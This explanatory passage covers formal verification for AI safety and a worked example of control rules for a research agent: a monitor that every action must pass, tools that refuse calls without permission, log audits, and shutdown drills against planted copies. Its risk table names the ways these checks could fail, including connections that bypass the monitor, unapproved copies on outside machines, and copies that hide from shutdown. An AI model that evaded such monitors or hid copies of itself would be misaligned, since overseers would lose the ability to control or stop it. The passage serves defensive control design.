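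The remaining objection is the amount of labour required. Engineers have fully verified some important software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, but it took experts a great deal of work. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but he thinks that modelling and specification are harder, and that AI good enough to do them might already be dangerous. The post predicts that AI assistants will draft models and look for gaps while people audit the results. It cites automated theorem proving, where the success rate on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

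That figure supports the part of the argument that Dickson already accepts. The evidence on specifications is weaker, as the tests of machine translation into temporal logic showed. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved towards cybersecurity in 2026, which is consistent with this because the system to be modelled there is mostly software.

### Evidence for the research agent's rules

Every guarantee about the monitor assumes that no action bypasses it, so the company makes this a rule of its own:

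$$\Box\,(\textit{execute}(a) \rightarrow \textit{allowed}(a))$$

Each tool refuses any call that doesn't carry the monitor's permission for that exact call. If the monitor crashes, the agent can do nothing until staff restart the monitor. Every night, a separate program compares the tools' logs with the monitor's and reports any action that appears only in the tools' logs.

The company then writes down what supports each rule and what would undermine it:

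| Rule | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and reading | Proof about the monitor | A wrong label, or a connection that bypasses the monitor |
| Starting instances | Proof about the monitor, and a comparison of the register with the cloud bill | A copy on a machine that the company doesn't pay for |
| Self-modification | Proof for protected files and notes, and tests for new instructions | A harmful instruction that the tests don't cover |
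| Leak probability at most 0.001 | World model, and at least 3,000 clean runs for each version | A client who behaves differently from the model |
| Shutdown within 60 seconds | Drills with an unapproved copy that staff have planted | A copy that hides better than the planted ones |

For the shutdown rule, 300 successful drills would show with 95% confidence that the shutdown fails at most 1% of the time against copies like the planted ones. The drills have to run with the start rule off, because otherwise the monitor would block the planted copy and the shutdown would go untested.
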